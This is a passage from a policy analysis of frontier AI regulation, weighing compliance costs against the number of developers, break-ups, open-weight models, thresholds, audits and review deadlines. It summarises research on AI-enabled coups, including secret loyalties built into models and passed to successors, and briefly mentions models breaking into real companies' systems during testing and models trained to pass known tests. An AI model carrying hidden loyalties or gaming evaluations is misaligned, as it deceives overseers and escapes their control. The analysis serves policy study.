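Separating chips, cloud and models would duplicate less of the work. If the same company split into a chip maker and a cloud provider with $20 billion each and a model developer with $10 billion, only the developer would have models to test. The total compliance cost would stay near $100 million, although the cloud provider would have to guard any models it stored. The developer would still pay 1 percent, and it could no longer draw on the profits of the other two businesses.

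*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes making Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have about two-thirds of the cloud market, sell either their cloud businesses or the AI products that depend on them. The separated companies could not share staff or board members, so they could not share a compliance team. One of the six reasons for separation that Ramzanali borrows from the legal scholar Lina Khan is to stop a company from using profits in one market to extend its dominance in another. But those profits may also pay for safety work. Ramzanali responds to the worry about money by arguing that separated businesses could be worth more to their shareholders, partly because some customers avoid buying from a competitor.

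A separation could leave newcomers better off. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider will give its own AI products lower prices or better access to computing. If ending such favouritism cut computing prices by 10 percent for the second-tier developer in the cost sheet, that developer would save $30 million a year, which equals its whole compliance bill excluding the cost of delay. The plan would have less effect on companies that own their computers, because it exempts data centres that a company uses only for itself, as Meta does.

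### The case for having few developers

Some people accept a smaller field for the sake of safety, or even consider it an advantage. If a regulator has 60 specialists who can test frontier models, it can assign 20 to each of three developers but only six to each of ten. Agreements are also easier to reach and verify, because three developers form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. And a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one poorly guarded developer, which a smaller field is less likely to contain.

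Events in June 2026 showed how fast a government can act when it deals with only a few companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. This speed worries the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than laws.

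*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the idea furthest, proposing that the United States and its allies form a partnership with private companies. The partnership would gradually take over the largest training runs, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Private developers could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power.

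Forethought doubts that even a single Western project would be much safer. A government could reduce racing between several projects by regulating them, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, but a very large one may have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones, and it would be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do harm, mainly because it would concentrate power.

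A safety rule that reduced the number of developers from five to three or four would bring only part of the promised benefits. Inspectors would have fewer companies to visit, but the remaining developers would still compete. Most of the gain in coordination comes from having a single project, which also carries the greatest political danger.

### How a small field could become a political danger

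Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was an early critic of licensing. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues as follows:

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
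3. People inside the company keep full access. They can study and modify the model, and use it to build the next one faster.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these insiders gain a huge advantage over everyone else, including the officials who regulate them.
5. Anyone who wants power then has a strong reason to join such a company, take it over or steal its model.

Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that argument, because the models entered real companies' systems while their developers were only testing them. Howard also thought most large companies could afford the roughly $100 million it cost to train a leading model in 2023. A cost of $10 billion would exclude most of them without any licensing law. Regulation is only one cause of the gap between insiders and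 everyone else, which remains a serious problem.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group might use this advantage to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The head of a company could also have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually some models with that loyalty would run military equipment. Finally, a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military systems.

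Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, but still serious if several do. It recommends that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier, and that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Its three scenarios require AI to exceed top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and two of them also require governments or armies to rely heavily on AI.

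Each additional developer could discover a rival's plot, but could also start one. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of having a leader who plants a secret loyalty, and each rival has an independent chance of discovering it. The table gives the approximate chance that a plot goes undiscovered.

| Number of developers | Each rival has a 30% chance of discovery | Each rival has a 50% chance of discovery |
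|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Losing the fifth developer raises the risk in both cases, but with poor detection one developer is no riskier than five. The table probably understates the risk from a single developer, because its plot would be more likely to succeed if nobody else had comparable AI. It probably also overstates what second-tier developers contribute, since they may lack the computing power or the access to examine a leader's model.

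A small number of companies can agree on safety more easily, but they could also more easily cooperate at the public's expense. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Such statements show that the companies wanted to slow down together, but not that they made a binding agreement or meant to raise prices.

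### Would the field be small without safety rules?

A third view is that safety rules hardly conflict with spreading control over AI, because money and chips determine the number of developers whatever the law requires. Compliance costs look trivial beside what large technology companies invest. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips.

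The earlier example of a frontier market with room for five developers supports this view. If the government split one of the five into three, there would be seven developers. Each would earn only $6.25 billion towards its $10 billion fixed cost, and two would have to leave unless investors covered their losses. The break-up would therefore not increase the number of developers, even without a safety rule.

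Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the same index that Johnson and colleagues used for websites' suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index value.

| What the index measures | Index | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by frontier models produced (2025) | About 490 | 20 |
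| Developers, by use of their models | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud providers | 1,410 | 7 |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1 |

American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The markets for AI models and cloud computing are below that level, while those for chip parts and equipment are far above it. American competition law can do little about the most concentrated stages because foreign firms dominate them. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, and ASML of the Netherlands makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Breaking up American AI companies would leave every successor dependent on the same two firms.

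The table is also evidence against the idea that capital alone fixes the number of developers. Leading models are enormously expensive, yet the market for models is the least concentrated stage. The figure for use may understate concentration, since it comes from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, and leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Even so, many second-tier developers evidently survive, and these are the companies a safety rule could remove. Capital costs therefore explain the small number of frontier developers much better than the size of the whole field.

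The number of developers may also fall for financial reasons. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals. Compliance costs would matter more in a crash because investors would no longer cover a weak developer's losses.

### Where open-weight models fit

Open-weight models spread the use of AI more widely than a break-up could, because nobody needs the developer's permission to use or modify them. Akimitsu found that Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open-weight, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. But a developer can no longer perform some of the duties in a strict safety rule once it has published a model's weights.

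| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes, but the tests should include versions with the safeguards removed |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about, since it can't see how others use the model |
| Protect the weights from theft | Only until release |
| Block dangerous requests | Only on its own service |
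| Correct or withdraw a released model | No, because it can't recall copies |

Anthropic was able to suspend its models in June 2026 because they ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, users could have kept running the models. A law that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would therefore ban open-weight models above the law's coverage threshold, whatever the cost of compliance. California's SB 1047 would have avoided this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Open release would have stayed legal, but the shutdown requirement would not have protected the public from other copies.

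Howard argues that openness makes people safer because far more of them want to prevent attacks than to commit them, and these defenders need full access to powerful models. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* warns that once rivals and open models match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, a smaller and less expert group could disrupt important digital systems at a politically decisive moment. Open release makes it harder for one company to keep powerful AI to itself, but it also helps small outside groups do damage. Which effect matters more probably depends on how dangerous the model is and whether defenders had time to prepare before its release.

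Being allowed to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Holding them would require 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people can use such a model only through a company that owns the hardware.

Control over the distribution of AI models may also become concentrated. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, for almost $13 billion. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' chips. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations told European authorities that Europe could replace its dependence on a few model developers with dependence on one chip maker. The European Union might not normally review the purchase, because Hugging Face's revenue of $150 million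 is below the threshold.

### Developers, owners or people with access?

Counting developers can overstate how widely control is spread, because some developers have financial ties to their rivals. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains, according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals, but it also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. These ties make the two companies less independent of each other, though Google's stake doesn't give it control of Anthropic.

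A developer can also lose its independence without a formal merger. In *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, three senators object to deals in which a large company licenses a smaller one's technology and hires its best people. The smaller company still legally exists, so a count of developers might include it long after it has stopped competing.

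Breaking up an AI company may likewise create new developers without new owners. When a court ordered Standard Oil broken up in 1911, shareholders received shares in each of the 34 successor companies, and John D. Rockefeller kept a large stake in all of them. An AI company's successors could also start with the same owners, who would lose money if the successors competed hard with each other.

The number of people with access is also a weak measure of how widely control is spread, because hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot and still have no say in how its developer trains it, what it refuses to do or whether it remains available. Access does matter for prices and opportunity, and governments can protect it without breaking up any company. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid developers from discriminating unfairly against competitors in price, speed or quality of service. Their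 rule wouldn't duplicate any testing, but it would leave the same few companies in control.

Which number to count depends on the concern. For coups, it is the number of separately controlled developers with models close to the best. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one. This would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals without adding a developer. For prices, it is the number of good substitutes a customer can choose from, including cheaper and open-weight models. For variety in safety research, it is the number of organisations that can train or closely study capable models.

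A safety rule that drove out second-tier developers would therefore do little immediate harm to the balance of power at the frontier, where those companies were not yet a serious check. It would do more harm to customers and independent research. The long-term political harm could also be large if, as with the missing apps, the rule stopped a company that would later have succeeded.

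## Can safety rules be strict without shutting out newcomers?

A government that wants both strict rules and many developers can excuse small developers from some duties or make the duties cheaper to meet. These choices have different effects in the earlier example, where each of five developers had a 4 percent chance of a serious failure in a year and a strict rule cut that to 2 percent. Suppose the fifth developer can't afford to comply.

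| Outcome | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| There is no rule | 18.5% |
| The government exempts the fifth developer | 11.5% |
| The government helps it comply | 9.6% |
| It leaves | 7.8% |

Exempting the fifth developer keeps about two-thirds of the strict rule's benefit, and helping it comply keeps more than four-fifths. But if its models were so weak that its chance of failure was only 1 percent, the total chance of failure with an exemption would be 8.7 percent, not much worse than if it had left the market. Whether to exempt small developers therefore depends on how dangerous their models can be.

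### Where should the line be?

With a threshold based on training computation, a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gives better answers when it has more time to reason, and a count of training computation doesn't reflect this. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training, such as whether to include the computation used to write artificial training data or a failed run that the developer restarted.

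A threshold based on capability would cover a cheap but dangerous model and exempt an expensive but harmless one. But a newcomer would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the rule applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the rule.

Revenue is easier to check and spares companies that have few customers, but it misses a rich laboratory that has nothing on sale.

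Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company, much as American law regulates many banks and insurers. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, so legislators could revise the threshold less often. The rule could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen training method. Covered companies could report at regular intervals, so regulators wouldn't have to decide which updates count as a new model. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

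A high spending threshold would protect newcomers well, but dangerous abilities become cheaper to build over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model that cost $2 billion, another developer could reproduce it a year later for about $200 million and remain exempt. A rule for the largest companies would then give the public about a year's warning, which is useful only if hospitals, banks and governments use the time to strengthen their defences. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They suggest heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure and, if there are few enough of these developers, a separate rule for them.

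### Do firms stay just below the line?

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. In a 2016 paper, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Some of the firms reporting 49 employees may have been larger, since Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found evidence that firms near the threshold under-report their staff.

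Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers also stay small to avoid rules, but a revenue threshold would probably hold back few successful ones. Suppose a developer with a 20 percent profit margin has to start spending $11 million a year on tests, audits and reporting when its revenue reaches $500 million. It would need another $55 million in revenue to restore its profit. A French manufacturer might take years to grow that much, but an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would do it in about eight weeks.

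Developers are more likely to stay below a computation threshold, because a model trained with 99 percent of that amount is almost as good as one trained with all of it. They might also count their computation in whatever way keeps them below the threshold, as some French firms seem to have done with their staff.

Duties that rise in steps make each threshold less important. If the $11 million in the example were split into four equal steps, each would require only about $14 million in extra revenue. The most useful first step would be a cheap, short test for the worst dangers, required even of developers too small to owe the government a full safety plan. Large developers would also need outside audits and stronger security. The test would close part of the gap that an exemption leaves, but a developer that knew which test it faced could train its model to pass.

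Mehta would go further and replace the line with a sliding scale. A model's score would be its training computation multiplied by two fractions, one for how independently it can act and one for how widely it is used. Safety requirements would rise with the score, and a worrying result on a test of dangerous abilities could tighten them immediately. Someone would have to estimate both fractions, and Mehta expects developers to argue for low ones, as banks did when they estimated the riskiness of their own loans. Mehta therefore proposes a standard table of values and a right for outsiders to audit them. That would limit the abuse, but a start-up might find the score harder to predict than a simple threshold.

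### Who should pay for the tests?

A government can keep a testing requirement and pay for the tests itself. Small American drug companies get a limited form of this help. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review an application that included clinical data, and a company with fewer than 500 employees could have the fee waived for its first application. But the waiver doesn't cover the clinical trials, which cost far more. Waiving an AI developer's registration fee would likewise do little if the developer still had to pay for the tests.

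The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would raise the yearly budget of the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from $15 million to $100 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). In the earlier cost sheet, a second-tier developer spent $8 million a year on in-house tests and audits, so $100 million would cover about twelve such companies if the center did nothing else.

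Most of the draft's help for small developers is less direct. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a standard template for documenting models, so newcomers would not have to design their own. The draft would also give small companies access to public computing resources for research. It would create facilities for testing AI systems, but users would normally have to reimburse the national laboratories for the resources used.

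Large developers could contribute too. The draft would let the center charge them fees, and Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for outside evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Suppose three leaders with $50 billion in revenue each and five second-tier developers with $200 million each split the $40 million cost of testing the smaller companies' models in proportion to revenue. Each leader would pay about $13 million, less than 1 percent of its own compliance bill, and each smaller developer would pay about $53,000. Pooled funding also prevents a developer from threatening to drop a strict evaluator.

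Public funding for tests gives up little safety if the standard stays the same. However, a developer that relies on a public laboratory may never hire its own specialists, who could have found problems during training, when they are easier to fix. An error at a single laboratory could also affect every developer that uses it, and a small laboratory could have a long queue. A two-month delay would cost a second-tier developer more than it saved on the free tests.

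### Could newcomers rent security?

A secure building costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so developers could save more by sharing one than by sharing most other duties. In the earlier example, a $100 million facility took a sixth of the second-tier developer's yearly budget. If ten developers shared it, each would pay $10 million, or less than 2 percent of that budget.

Companies in other areas already rely on outside providers to meet some of their security requirements. A small online shop usually lets a payments company handle card numbers, because this spares it most of the card industry's security requirements. A software company that sells to the American government can build its product on an approved cloud service and rely on the provider for many of the required safeguards. An AI safety rule could let a developer meet part of its security duty by training and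 storing its models with an approved provider.

Sharing would not protect a developer from its own employees, who need some access to the model wherever it is stored. It would also put several companies' models in one place, so a successful attack could expose all of them. The obvious providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, might favour their own AI products. A public or independent provider would avoid that conflict but would have to buy a lot of expensive computing equipment.

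Shared facilities are most promising for strong but ordinary security. A start-up would struggle with the restrictions of the highly secure data centre that RAND described, even if the government paid the rent.

### Would competing evaluators make compliance cheaper?

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required result, such as high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make a biological weapon. Each regulator would develop its own way to achieve that result, and every developer would have to hire a regulator. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but to keep their licences they would have to show the government that their methods worked. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be one of their customers.

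Competition among evaluators could help newcomers by lowering prices and encouraging some evaluators to specialise. Ball suggests that start-ups and open-weight developers might each have evaluators with standards suited to them. The main problem is that there are few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market, because each private regulator needs several clients and must risk losing them to a better rival.

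Suppose an evaluator needs $20 million a year for staff and computing. Twenty developers could support five evaluators, each with four clients paying $5 million. With only three developers, two evaluators would have to charge each developer an average of about $13 million. Google or OpenAI could easily pay that, but a newcomer might not be able to. A rule that reduces the number of developers can therefore make compliance more expensive for the next company that tries to enter. An evaluator with only one or two clients would also find it hard to fail a company like Google or OpenAI.

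Hadfield and Clark's main remedy is a global market in which several countries license the same evaluators. This would help if foreign developers joined, though American and Chinese developers might not trust the same companies with their secrets. Evaluators could also spread their costs by testing AI products for hospitals or banks.

Competition among evaluators could also weaken the rules. Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the US aviation regulator delegated checks without enough money to oversee them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, paying them only for catching unsafe developers fails, because good regulators deter unsafe behaviour and so lose their income. They then stop investing in better tests, and developers become careless again. The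 market works better if the government pays regulators by default and withholds the money when they miss something they should have found, but the government must then be able to discover such failures itself. The model also assumes 50 developers and 50 regulators, far more than there are at the frontier of AI.

Ball's own plan is voluntary. A developer that passed a yearly audit by a licensed private auditor would be protected from lawsuits over harm its users caused by misusing its models. If the government found an auditor negligent, it could revoke the auditor's licence, and all of that auditor's clients would lose their protection. This would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. But if there were only two auditors, revoking one licence could remove protection from half the industry, so the government might hesitate to do it.

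A voluntary plan would not force any newcomer out, but it would not set a minimum safety standard for all developers either. A start-up with little money to lose in court has less reason to seek protection from lawsuits, so the plan might have the least effect on the developers that most need to improve.

A market of this kind is beginning to form. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California's SB 813, which provides for standards that AI auditors can apply, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reported that the governor had also signed a bill to create a state register of auditors. But industry groups quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813 called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". Illinois's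 2028 start date gives auditors time to train staff, which should make the first audits cheaper and better.

### Could AI do the compliance work?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI systems will increasingly do the work that safety rules require. They can already attack other models to look for weaknesses, and future systems may run most safety tests, write reports and answer regulators' questions. If so, forecasts of compliance costs based on today's prices will be too high. The savings would matter most to small developers, because each specialist's salary takes up a larger share of their budget.

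The institute would also let a legislature pass a rule now but delay its start until compliance became cheap. In its example, the rule bans the unauthorised export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that

- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of harmless models
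- missed no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- was available to every covered developer on fair terms.

This would limit the cost of testing for every developer, whereas a threshold only ensures that the developers who must pay are rich. A test with those error rates would still need human review, because if one model in a hundred were dangerous, about half of the models it flagged would be harmless.

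The harmful ability could arrive before the cheap test, and the institute accepts that a rule could then start too late. The delay would apply to the leaders as well as to newcomers, even though the leaders can already afford expensive tests. The institute hopes the promise of a future market will encourage companies to build the test, but developers that dislike the rule would have a reason not to help. A better version would bind the largest developers immediately and let only smaller ones wait for the cheap test.

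Some costs will remain. AI software can't guard a data centre's doors or shorten a six-month waiting period. Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the computation each test uses, and it may lead regulators to demand more tests. The leading developers might benefit first, since they have the best models for the work.

### How long should a review take?

If a law requires approval before release, a shorter wait could help newcomers more than any subsidy for testing. If each month of delay costs the second-tier developer $50 million, cutting the wait from three months to one would save it $100 million, more than twelve times what free tests and audits would save. Limiting the approval time would not help under a law that lets developers release models without waiting, as most current American proposals do.

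The FDA promised to decide most drug applications within a set time in return for the fees that helped speed up its reviews. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to cause safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult applications may also take longest to review, so the deadlines may not have caused all of the problems. Still, a reviewer who runs out of time may approve a product that needed more study.

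The safety risk of a review deadline depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would give a developer a reason to answer questions slowly until time runs out. It would be safer to pause the deadline while the regulator waits for information, then allow release to a few supervised customers if the regulator is late. The developer would start to earn money, and the regulator could still refuse a full release. A limited release would be unsafe for a model that could cause a catastrophe even while running only on the developer's own computers, and impossible for an open-weight model.

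### Which options work best?

The ranking below starts with the options that keep developers' duties in place and reduce what newcomers pay to meet them. The order is a judgement, because no government has tried most of these options on AI developers.

| Rank | Option | Reduction in the entry effect | Loss of the conduct effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public or pooled payment for small developers' tests | Moderate | Very small, if the standard stays the same | Drug fee waivers, which are much narrower |
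| 2 | Time limits on review, without automatic approval | Large if the law requires approval, otherwise none | Small to moderate | Good evidence from drugs on speed, disputed evidence on safety |
| 3 | Shared secure computing | Moderate, and large if the law requires special buildings | Small, but attacks could affect several developers | Shared security in payments and government software |
| 4 | Duties that rise in steps | Moderate | Small if every capable model gets a basic test | French evidence on the harm that single thresholds do |
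| 5 | Automated compliance, without delaying the rule | Possibly large in time | Small if the tools are reliable | Mostly forecasts |
| 6 | Competing private evaluators | Uncertain in a field this small | Moderate, if evaluators compete to be lenient | Mathematical models and failures in other industries |
| 7 | Full exemption for small developers | Large below the threshold | Large if small developers can build dangerous models | Common in law, little evidence on AI safety |
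| 8 | No rule for anyone until compliance is cheap | Large | Total until the rule starts | None |

A government could combine the first four. A small developer would still have to fix whatever the tests found. No subsidy should remove that cost, because the rule exists to make developers fix dangerous models.

If small developers' models were clearly harmless, the order would change and a full exemption would be the best choice, since it costs the government nothing and leaves newcomers free to grow. As dangerous abilities become cheaper to build, exempting small developers reduces safety more, and the case for paying their compliance costs becomes stronger.
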